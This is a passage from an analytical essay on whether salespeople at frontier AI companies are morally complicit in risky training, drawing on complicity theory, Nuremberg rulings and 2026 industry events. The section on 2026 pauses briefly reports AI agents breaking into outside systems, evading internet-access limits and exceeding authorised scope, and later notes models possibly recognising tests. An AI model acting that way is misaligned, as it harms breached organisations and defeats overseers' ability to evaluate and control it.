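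This shows that evidence of users' approval could outweigh experts' doubts at OpenAI, at least when the doubts were vague. It doesn't show that anyone was in a hurry, since OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, a sales target or a rival's launch. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the people who decided worked in product or research. The update changed the model's personality and didn't make it much more capable, so the episode is at most a small-scale example of what release pressure might do with a more dangerous model. But growth teams routinely use A/B tests like these, and a growth lead who argues for a launch because users like it is making much the same argument that prevailed here.

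### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 went against the pressure to release. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after four of its models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited these decisions to an open letter that both companies had endorsed. But Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped the companies would act "proactively" next time. After an accident, even a company that cared only about money might stop for a while to avoid lawsuits and new laws.

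OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when an agent got around limits on its internet access. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

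Of these, the GPT-6.1 decision is probably the strongest evidence against release pressure. A company testing a model for release has paid for most of the training but has yet to earn anything from the model, so the temptation to launch should be greatest then.

Anthropic's best-publicised delay came before training began. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei put off pretraining the next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that the start moved from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He says that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is also moving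 more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, having already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the six weeks for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Its sceptical author still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

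The delay also had little effect on what Anthropic could sell that autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. A model that starts pretraining in January won't bring in revenue for months. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so there was a good commercial reason for a delay as well as a safety reason.

A company gives up more by holding back a finished model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If that's right, it is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to lose sales than the six weeks are.

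Caution may sometimes help sales. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though it does make it hard to argue that they punished it.

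These cases are a poor sample for judging how strong commercial pressure usually is. Companies tend to announce that they delayed a model for safety, but they have no reason to announce that they cut a week of testing to meet a launch date. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi answers that it sometimes gives something up in the near term to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

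Anthropic told investors that releasing ever more capable models is essential to winning customers and growing revenue, and that stronger safeguards can delay new models. Safeguards on existing models can also reduce sales. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It continues to earn revenue from such customers while it investigates them.

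Executives would feel some pressure to release models regardless of what their sales teams did, because they can see what rivals are releasing. Commercial staff add to that pressure when, for example, a seller promises a customer a new model by March or a growth team argues that usage will fall without a launch. Nobody has published enough about release decisions to show how often such arguments succeed.

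### How rivals respond to a successful product

A popular product may also speed up training at other companies. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that ChatGPT's success had led Google's management to declare a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within two months.

In 2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by the Korea Times that Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. That motive is the reporters' interpretation. Opus 5.5 appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out Astra, far too soon for Astra to have caused Anthropic to train it. At most, Astra affected the launch date and perhaps the final testing.

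Companies also respond by cutting prices. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. The effect of a price war on training isn't obvious, because each request brings in less money but customers make more requests. A Morningstar analyst quoted by Yeni Şafak thought that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

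It is harder to show that a company started a bigger training run because a rival was winning customers. This is plausible, since a company losing customers to a better model needs to improve its own, but training can also speed up for other reasons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

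Even where competition drives training, rivals may be reacting mainly to the work of capabilities staff. If Astra worried Anthropic, that was largely because it was a very good model. The claim that ordinary commercial work provokes rivals into training more is still conjecture. A company that loses a large account to a better sales team may just hire better salespeople.

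## When funding an activity counts as contributing to it

Premise 3 is that whoever produces the revenue contributes to the training. This isn't obvious for a salesperson at Anthropic in late 2026, because the company has more cash than it can quickly spend on chips and plans to start pretraining its next model in January whether or not she meets her quota. Legal philosophers disagree about what contributing requires. John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that an accomplice must have some causal influence on the wrong. Christopher Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that a person can be an accomplice without having any.

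### Help that actually helps

On Gardner's view, accomplices affect the world through principals. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer and the client is an accomplice to the killing. Gardner thinks nobody can kill, torture or enslave by getting someone else to do it. Both the hitman and his client, however, have acted with fatal consequences.

So the seller's role depends on how critics describe the company's wrong. If the wrong is doing anything that raises the risk of a catastrophe, a seller whose deals raise that risk at all commits the wrong herself, as a very minor principal. If the wrong is training a dangerous model without the right to do so, only the company commits it, and she can be at most an accomplice. Premise 1 is about training, so it fits the second description.

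Following English law, Gardner also thinks someone can be an accomplice by giving help the principal didn't need. If a burglar uses tools that someone lent him, the lender is an accomplice even if the burglar could have got in without them, because the tools did help with this burglary. If the burglar had left them in his van, the lender would only have tried to help.

A salesperson is like the lender. Once the company has spent her customers' money on compute for training, she has helped, even if investors would have paid instead. If the deal collapses at the last minute, she has only tried to help. In a later article, *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008), Gardner adds that accomplices contribute in causally different ways, so supplying money needn't contribute in the same way as supplying a design.

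None of this makes her guilty yet. On Gardner's view, she can try to justify her help before anyone calls her an accomplice, but on Lepora and Goodin's definition she is already complicit, and her justification is considered later, under premise 5. Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) is stricter than either and holds that an accomplice's contributing action is always blameworthy.

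### Taking part without making a difference

Kutz (2000) begins *Complicitous Accountability* with the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 and holds every member of the bomber crews accountable for the firestorm. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post by Peter Levine, compares the airmen with someone at home in Iowa at the time. An airman who said he didn't care what had happened, because he personally had no effect on the number of deaths, would seem morally defective. The person in Iowa had no such connection to the bombing.

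Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the principle that Kutz draws from such cases. People are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference [they] make." People participate intentionally when they do their own part in something a group does together, as when one friend buys the wine and another the cheese for a picnic. According to Kutz, intentional participation establishes only that a person is accountable in some form, and the form depends on her position.

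In the 2007 article, Kutz applies a similar idea to crime, arguing that help need only be of a kind that could have contributed to the crime. He discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men talking about robbing a liquor store and went to keep watch outside without telling them. Larkin arrived after the burglary was over, so the court didn't treat him as an accomplice. Kutz thinks a lookout who came in time would have been one, even if he never needed to shout a warning. Another of his examples is someone who gives a criminal money in case the criminal's own funds run out.

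Many of Anthropic's sellers are now in a position close to that example, since much of the money they bring in goes into a reserve that the company may or may not need for compute. On Kutz's view, providing the reserve can be enough to count as contributing. On Gardner's view, a seller whose revenue sits unspent has not contributed so far, unless the reserve is already having an effect. It may be having one if suppliers sign long contracts because they can see that Anthropic has the cash to pay.

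But Kutz's principle also requires her to take part in the training intentionally, and many sellers would deny that they do, saying that they sell software and leave the training to others. Pauer-Studer describes two of Kutz's replies to this sort of excuse. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz thinks that the engineer's continued work with the company makes him complicit, though he may be sceptical of its aims. In the second, Miriam leans towards pacifism but does research in a Defense Department-funded university lab on technology that will probably go into weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

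Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they could keep the lab and the weapons apart in their minds without strain. She would ask instead whether a person's innocent description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation that employs her.

This test shows a difference between sales jobs that the money alone doesn't. A person who sells search advertisements for Google may do more to fund Gemini than the people who sell Gemini. But she can describe her whole job without mentioning AI models, and Google would still need her if it stopped training them. A person who sells Claude is selling the product of past training. Her customers mostly want the newest models, so if Anthropic stopped training, she would soon have very little to offer them.

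Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly. The wider principle would apply more easily to a seller who knows about the training but is indifferent to it.

Both accounts count many people as contributors. On Gardner's, outsiders such as customers and electricity companies contribute because the company uses what they supply. On Kutz's, the doubtful cases are insiders, such as a cook in the staff canteen. Premise 3 is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, but it also establishes less, because both accounts cover people whom nobody wants to blame.

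### "My customers' money paid for something else"

Money is interchangeable, so once a customer's payment is in the company's account, nobody can say whether it bought chips for training or paid the office rent. A salesperson might conclude from this that none of her sales paid for any particular training run.

Nobody can trace the dollars a salesperson brings in to a particular use, but that doesn't show that her sales don't fund training. By the same reasoning, no taxpayer pays for schools. Even restricting how the money is spent may not keep it from supporting training. Suppose one of her customers insists that Anthropic spend every dollar of a $1 million contract on serving. If Anthropic was going to spend that much on serving anyway, the clause frees $1 million of other money, which it can use for training. A better defence would be that the training budget doesn't depend on revenue,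 perhaps because no more chips are available at any price. That may sometimes be true, but it is a claim about how executives make decisions, and tracing the money wouldn't settle it.

A taxpayer whose government is fighting an unjust war also pays into a common pool, and few people would blame her much. Her excuse is that the state will punish her if she refuses, not that her money is mixed with everyone else's. If a rich man sends the same treasury a large gift during the war, his money is mixed in too, yet he plainly supports the war effort in a way that she doesn't. Nobody forces salespeople to take jobs at an AI company, so they are more like the rich man in this respect, although they earn a salary and he gets nothing back.

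Reynolds (2016), in *Complicity as Political Rhetoric*, makes a similar point about choice. He would judge a very poor person who buys stolen goods less complicit than an affluent one, who could easily avoid it. He also asks whether someone who votes for low taxes is complicit in the poverty that follows from spending cuts. He thinks such questions show that complicity is too vague a concept for exact analysis and is better suited to political persuasion. There can still be clear cases on each side, even if he may be right that the concept has no exact boundary, and the taxpayer and the donor seem to be two of them.

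It is harder to decide whether suppliers of ordinary goods contribute to what their customers do. Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, describes a dealer who sells a shotgun to a bank robber after failing to check the customer's police record. Kutz asks whether the "they" in "they robbed the bank" includes the dealer. People may disagree about him, but hardly anyone would include the shop that sold the robbers their lunch. Unlike lunch, a gun is especially useful for robbery, and the dealer skipped a check meant to keep guns from people like this customer.

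Money and lunch are both useful for almost any activity, but a robber can easily go without lunch, while frontier training needs so much money that only a few companies can afford it. A caterer who supplies Anthropic's office can fairly say that she sells the same sandwiches to everyone and that training would hardly be affected if she stopped, but the sales force as a whole can't say that about $81 billion a year in revenue.

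### Three Nuremberg judgments and a lawsuit against Twitter

Courts have had to decide when providing money or services makes someone a party to another person's crime. Some of the distinctions judges drew to explain their rulings also apply to funding AI training, though the rulings don't show whether anyone at an AI company has done wrong.

Harvard Law School's *Transcript for NMT 11* lists Karl Rasche, a director of the Dresdner Bank, among the 21 defendants in the Ministries case at Nuremberg. His bank had lent large sums to SS businesses that used concentration camp prisoners as workers. In its judgment of April 1949, the American tribunal found that Rasche must have known what the loans were for, but acquitted him on that charge. The judges compared a bank to a merchant who sells building materials knowing that the building will be used unlawfully. They reasoned that a bank sells credit,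 earns interest and doesn't become a partner in the borrower's business. Such loans might well deserve moral condemnation, they said, but they were not prepared to call them a crime under international law. The tribunal did convict Rasche of plunder and of membership in the SS.

Another American tribunal convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick in December 1947 for contributing a much smaller sum, as well as on other charges. He belonged to a circle of businessmen around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and his firm paid about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year into a fund for Himmler's use. Flick said in his defence that he had understood the money to be for Himmler's cultural hobbies. The tribunal found that he had in effect given Himmler a blank cheque and had kept paying after the SS's crimes were widely known. It reasoned that some of the money must have helped to maintain the SS, and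 thought it didn't matter whether that part was spent on salaries or on lethal gas.

In Flick, the tribunal almost explicitly rejected the objection about interchangeable money. Tracing doesn't explain why the tribunals treated the two men differently either, because Rasche's loans were much easier to connect with forced labour than Flick's gifts were with any particular crime. Knowledge doesn't explain it, since both tribunals thought the defendant knew enough. The main difference was that Rasche's bank did ordinary business with the SS on commercial terms, while Flick supported it and asked for nothing specific in return. Different panels decided the two cases, and they might not have agreed with each other.

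Timing can also matter. In another Nuremberg case, the tribunal acquitted an SS official named Klein, who had handled a Dresdner Bank credit for building work at Wewelsburg, a castle the SS was converting. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume V*, records that others had obtained the credit on Himmler's orders before Klein became involved, and that the man who spent the money did not have to account to him for it. A salesperson who joined Anthropic in October 2026 could make a similar argument about chips the company had ordered the year before, but not about chips it orders later.

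In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that their complaint did not amount to a claim of aiding and abetting the attack. The platforms had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had mostly been indifferent to it, and nothing connected them closely with this particular attack. The Court said that the weaker that connection is, the more deliberate and substantial the help has to be. The plaintiffs also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with the group, but they didn't say how much, and the Court observed that it might have been only $50.

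A paying customer of Anthropic has a good defence against a charge of complicity under either Rasche or *Taamneh*. She is an outsider buying a service at the going rate, and she has little connection to any one training run. A salesperson's connection to a particular run is just as weak, but the company pays her to make it succeed, so she can't claim to deal with it at arm's length or to be indifferent to how it does. Under *Taamneh*, help can also be so pervasive that the helper is responsible for everything the organisation does. If any of a company's commercial work fits that description, it is the work of the whole sales force, not that of one employee.

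### Whether a seller differs from her customers

The money from a sale comes from the buyer, so if the buyer is blameless, it may seem odd to blame the salesperson.

Suppose a charity secretly passes donations to a violent militia. The donors are innocent because they think they are paying for clinics. The fundraiser knows where the money goes and keeps raising it, so he contributes to the militia through people who have done nothing wrong. A seller at an AI company could likewise contribute to a wrong through blameless customers, and their innocence would not automatically make her innocent. The comparison is harsh on her, though, because she need not deceive anyone and her customers get something useful for their money.

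The amounts differ too. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot spends $240 a year. A seller who closes $20 million of business in the same year brings in as much as about 83,000 such subscribers. On Gardner's account, the amount may be most of the difference between the seller and a subscriber, so a very large customer can contribute more than a junior seller. Meta, one of Anthropic's biggest customers and also a rival developer, is an obvious candidate.

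On Kutz's account, a customer and a seller differ in more than how much they contribute. A customer who wants help with her code gets what she paid for once Claude writes it, even if Anthropic cancels its next model. She trades with the company but isn't part of it. The seller's work succeeds when the company gets the money, which it wants largely to train models. This seems a better reason than the amount for treating the two differently, because it still applies when the seller brings in little and the customer spends a lot.

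The buyer also makes a free choice after the seller's work is done. For Gardner that doesn't excuse the seller, since the hitman chose freely too. But it does mean she may take credit, or blame, for revenue she had little to do with. Growth teams sometimes know how much revenue they brought in, because holdout groups, which receive no messages, show what customers would have spent anyway. If 97 of every 100 customers who renewed after an email would have renewed without it, the growth lead who sent it brought in three of those renewals.

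### One sale and a large block of chips

AI companies order compute in very large blocks, so a salesperson at one can say that any single deal she closed almost certainly had no effect on training.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered an argument of this kind about buying meat in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 won't respond to most purchases, but about one purchase in 25 will prompt him to order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know whether her purchase will be the one that does so has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so on average she adds one chicken to his orders.

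The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of a company that orders compute in $1 billion blocks. If it orders another block after every 1,000 deals of $1 million each, each deal has a one in a thousand chance of triggering an order. The expected effect of a deal is therefore $1 million of compute, the same as if the company bought chips a few at a time. A seller who closes 40 such deals a year for five years has about a one in five chance of having triggered an order.

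Mark Budolfson, also a philosopher, thinks this reply assumes too much. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), he imagines a man who prints 20,000 very cheap T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. He would print more only if sales passed 18,000. In principle, one more customer could cause thousands of extra shirts to be printed, but sales never get near that threshold, so anyone who knows the business should expect her own purchase to cause almost no extra printing. Budolfson argues that real supply chains often contain similar slack, such as waste and spare stock, so the expected effect of a purchase can be far smaller than the average effect.

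If the company in the compute example has a large cushion of cash and spare capacity, the chance of one sale triggering an order might be one in 10 million instead of one in 1,000. The block would still be worth $1 billion, so the expected effect would fall from $1 million of compute to $100. The $1 million estimate could also be too low. If sales are close to a threshold and everyone in the office knows it, a deal might have a 1 in 50 chance of triggering the order, and its expected effect would be 20 times its own size. Something like this could happen early in 2027, when Anthropic can first decide whether to give up the capacity it rents from SpaceXAI.

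Anthropic certainly has spare cash. It has much less spare chip capacity, but that may not help the critic, because a company that already buys every chip it can get won't order more after another sale. However, unlike the T-shirt printer, whose sales have been flat for years, Anthropic is growing quickly. Its minimum purchase commitments rose nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026, so it must pass ordering thresholds often, and it bases its orders partly on forecasts that every recent sale affects slightly. A deal's expected effect on training is probably well below its average share in the short run and closer to that share over several years. Nobody can estimate the effect reliably without knowing how the company decides on its orders.

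Budolfson's objection threatens premise 3 only if contributing means increasing the total amount of training. Kutz doesn't require the seller to have any effect, and Gardner requires only that the company used what the seller supplied. The objection bears more on the degree of complicity, because critics object to imposing a risk, and someone who can be expected to add very little to the risk has done less of that.

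### Another seller, or another AI company

A seller may also say that if she hadn't closed the deal, a colleague would have. Suppose she brings in $20 million a year and the person who would otherwise have her job would bring in $17 million. If we count only the difference, she adds $3 million a year.

That $3 million reflects 80,000 Hours' point that the runner-up would probably do the job less well. The charity adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest AI companies are short of talent, so each extra recruit increases the total work a company gets done. It also says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision.

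The point about scarce talent is more convincing for researchers than for salespeople. In 2026 Anthropic's customers wanted more compute than it could supply, and a company in that position is short of chips more than salespeople. Another salesperson might mostly change which customers got the compute.

Gardner objects to subtracting what others would have done. An arms dealer who says that somebody else would have sold the weapons is right that the total might not change. But he has to justify the sales he made, and he would not have had to justify other dealers' sales. He can cite the sales he prevented only if preventing them was his reason for dealing, and it plainly wasn't. A salesperson at an AI company who excuses herself because her colleagues would have replaced her is in the same position. If everyone on the team could use this excuse, none of them would have contributed anything,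 yet the company would still have its revenue.

Sometimes the customer, rather than the seller, has an alternative. If six of a seller's ten customers would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, only four of her deals bring new money into frontier training, and the rest move it from one company to another. Gardner's condition applies here too. A seller can cite the business she took from Anthropic's rivals in her defence if she joined because she thought Anthropic was more careful than they were, but not if she joined because the product was easy to sell.

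Moving a customer from one AI company to another isn't necessarily neutral. 80,000 Hours notes that progress at one company could push others to race, but one company's gain may also slow another down because they compete for limited compute, talent and investment. The effect also depends on which rival loses the customer. OpenAI needs its customers' money, so losing one probably reduces what it can spend on training, at least eventually. Google can pay for most of its training from advertising. A seller who persuades a firm to switch from Gemini to Claude may therefore add to Anthropic's training budget while taking almost nothing from Google's.

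## What commercial staff know, intend and gain

Someone who posts a parcel for a neighbour without knowing it contains a bomb has helped to commit a murder but isn't to blame for it. So even if a seller's deals help pay for frontier training, premise 4 also requires that she contribute freely and know enough about what she is contributing to.

### What makes a contributor blameworthy

Lepora and Goodin set a fairly low minimum for complicity. Notes on their book, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, quote them as saying that contributing knowingly is enough. The contributor doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose or join him in doing anything. She can also be to blame if she didn't know but could and should have known. A seller who would be happy if Anthropic never trained another model can therefore meet this minimum, though on Kutz's account she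 could still argue that she wasn't taking part in the training intentionally.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their account of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how voluntary the contribution was, whether the person knew she was contributing, and whether she knew that what she was contributing to was wrong. It multiplies everything else in the formula, so without it there is no blame, however large the contribution. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is not to blame, even though her help is essential to the robbers. If only the shared purpose is missing, the second part of the formula is zero and the first part is unchanged.

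Few sellers could claim to be like the teller. The same summary mentions an engineer whose employer will sack her unless she helps build an oppressive system, which is closer to what an employee might face. Losing a job is a serious threat to some people, such as a seller on an American work visa, who may have only 60 days to find another employer. That probably reduces her blame if she stays. But most people who can sell software to large companies can find other work, even if it pays less, and nobody made them apply to an AI company.

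### Knowing about the contribution and knowing about the wrong

A seller at Anthropic or OpenAI almost certainly knows that her sales help pay for new models. She sells the latest one, customers ask her about the next, and Anthropic's prospectus, public since October 2026, describes how closely its revenue depends on releasing better models. She doesn't need to know how much one deal adds, which nobody outside the company can work out. Someone who sells search advertisements for Google, by contrast, might never have thought about whether her sales help pay for new models.

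A well-informed customer knows most of this too, so knowledge alone won't distinguish sellers from customers. Any difference has to come from the purpose of the seller's job or from how much money she brings in. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, raises a similar question about shoppers and argues that an objection to Kutz's account favours Lepora and Goodin's.

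It is harder to say whether a seller knows that the training is wrong, because philosophers disagree about how much a person must be aware of to be blamed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets out several possible conditions. The most demanding is that she must be aware that her conduct is wrong all things considered. That would excuse nearly every seller, but it would also excuse any chief executive who sincerely thinks he is doing the right thing, which is a reason to doubt it. A weaker condition is that she believes her act has the features that make it wrong, such as a real chance that the training will lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to the risk. The weakest is that she could have become aware of those features. Lepora and Goodin's "should have known" is closest to this.

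Whether she meets either of the weaker conditions depends mostly on what she believes, or could find out, about the danger. She doesn't have to expect a catastrophe, because the wrong in premise 1 is imposing the risk.

### What the companies have said about the danger

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A salesperson who joined one of these companies in 2024 could therefore have known that its chief executive took the possibility seriously.

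The warnings became harder to miss in 2026. Anthropic's prospectus describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Nolan adds that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that Anthropic admits its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop matching safety measures.

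Sam Altman told Fortune in September that it was "unacceptable" to run something like a 10% risk of wiping everyone out before 2030 or so, according to Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026). When the interviewer asked whether the chance was that high, he didn't endorse the figure and said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026). An OpenAI seller who heard the interview learned that her chief executive thought the danger serious enough to discuss in those terms, but not how big he thought it was.

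The prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out that any company listing on Wall Street must disclose potential risks to investors. Lawyers help to write these passages, and a company has good reason to include unlikely dangers, since shareholders can't easily complain later about a disclosed risk. On the other hand, thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company. Amodei's own estimate is probably better evidence of what he believes, because no securities law required him to give one.

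Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger also volunteered an estimate, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. He was giving his own view, not the company's, and he later said that the risk from today's models is low.

Many people disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that President Trump called such concerns "a hoax" and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the AI companies' fears a "distraction". Neither man is a neutral expert, but experts are divided too. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an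 outcome as bad as human extinction.

A seller with no technical training can't settle whether the danger is real, and it would be unfair to expect her to. But she can know about a danger without being sure that it is real. If she thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or zero, she should put it at 5%. To put it at 0.1%, she would have to be 99% sure that the sceptics are right and the chance is zero. These figures cover AI from every company, so the risk from her employer's training must be smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

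It seems fair to expect a salesperson at one of these companies in late 2026 to know that many informed people, including some of her colleagues, think the work might end in disaster, though she can't fairly be expected to know that they are right.

### Trusting the company's reassurances

Employees can't check everything themselves. A seller who tells a hospital that its data is secure is right to rely on the engineers who tested the system. But if one of them had told her that the tests didn't work, she would be reckless to keep saying the data is secure.

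Her position on the largest risks is closer to the second case. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic concedes that its models may be aware of being tested, and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A manager who tells his sales team that the safety researchers have everything under control is making a stronger claim than the company made to its investors.

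Reassurances can also address the wrong risk. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports Altman's view of OpenAI's flagship model. He may well be right, and that gives a seller a good answer to a customer who is nervous about using it. But the charge of complicity is about the models that the customer's money will help to train. Altman also said that OpenAI hasn't taken a 10% risk of killing everyone and wouldn't take one. That does address the charge, but in the same interview he said that "no lab has solved alignment" (the problem of making AI systems reliably act on human values) and that he didn't know how anyone could estimate the risk. His assurance is therefore mostly a promise about OpenAI's judgement. An employee might reasonably give it some weight if she has seen the company turn down money for safety, as it did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

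A seller may also tell herself that her deals pay for safety research, and they do pay for a little. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work during a sample week in July. At that rate, at most about $22,000 of the $364,000 in the earlier calculation for a $1 million deal went to safety.

Trusting too readily is a milder fault than wilful ignorance, which involves some effort not to find out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for American patents without telling him about the copying.

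By that standard, a seller who has never opened the 93 pages of risk warnings in the prospectus isn't wilfully ignorant. But if she suspects that the safety team is worried about the next model, and skips its open meeting because she would find it harder to sell afterwards, she can't excuse herself by saying that nobody told her. She may have a stronger duty to find out than an engineer who works on billing, because customers will ask her whether the company is acting safely and she will have to answer.

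### Four sellers with the same results

Suppose Ruth, Dan, Agnes and Omar sell for the same company. Each has a quota of $20 million a year and meets it exactly, with equally good customers. They contribute equally to training, so any difference in blame has to come from their attitudes or from what they know.

Ruth wants more powerful AI as soon as possible because she thinks it will cure diseases. She knows about the danger, and is pleased that her deals help pay for the next model. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, she is the most to blame because she shares the company's purpose. But a getaway driver who shares a robber's purpose wants somebody to lose their money, whereas Ruth, and presumably the company's leaders, don't want anyone to come to harm. For all of them the danger is a side effect of something they think is good, so sharing the company's purpose should count against Ruth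 much less than sharing a robber's would.

Dan has no interest in AI. He wants the company to train a better model because it will be easier to sell, and although he knows that many people think the training is dangerous, he doesn't let it bother him. He shares the company's purpose only as a means to his own, so he probably comes out less blameworthy than Ruth under the formula. That seems backwards, because Dan is risking other people's lives for a bonus, whereas Ruth is at least doing so to cure disease.

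Agnes thinks the training is reckless and wishes the company would stop. She stays because she likes her colleagues and the pay is good. She shares none of the company's purpose, but she is the one who most clearly knows she is contributing to something wrong. Lepora and Goodin wouldn't let her deny doing wrong "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure", a line the online summary quotes from their book. Her regret would count for more if it changed what she did, for example if she argued against a rushed launch. Feeling bad while closing her $20 million makes no difference to the people at risk.

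Omar thinks the danger is imaginary. If he has read the arguments on both sides and honestly found the sceptics more convincing, he bears little or no blame, even if he turns out to be wrong. If he settled on that view because it made the job more comfortable, and stopped reading when he found something that worried him, he is hardly less to blame than Dan. Other people may be unable to tell how he came to his view, and Omar himself may not know.

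If Omar is right about the danger, premise 1 is false and none of the four is complicit. Agnes would still have spent years doing something she believed helped endanger everyone, which doesn't reflect well on her.

The formula adds shared purpose as a separate term instead of multiplying it by the contribution, so when someone contributes very little, most of her blame can come from what she hopes for. Oddly, Ruth could end up far more blameworthy than Agnes, although their work has exactly the same effect. It would be more plausible for a shared purpose to add blame in proportion to the size of the contribution.

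### Commission and equity

Sellers usually earn a salary plus commission. Suppose a seller gets $150,000 in salary and another $150,000 in commission if she meets a sales quota of $20 million. Each $1 million deal then earns her $7,500. Commission rewards her for selling models that already exist, and she keeps it even if the company never trains another.

Equity is a share in the company. Employees typically receive it in stages over several years, which gives them a reason to stay. Suppose the same seller held $2 million of Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83. Her shares would have gained about $340,000 by the end of the first day of trading. Her own deals hardly affect their value. If a $1 million customer raised the share price by the same percentage as it raised Anthropic's run-rate revenue, she would gain about $25.

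Commission gives a seller a reason to close the deal, while equity gives her a reason to want the whole company to grow. Investors are paying largely for future growth, which depends on better models, so a seller with equity has a financial reason to hope the training goes ahead, even if she was indifferent to it before. That could turn an Agnes into a Dan. Equity gives her little extra reason for caution about the worst outcome, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave her no worse off than people who owned no shares.

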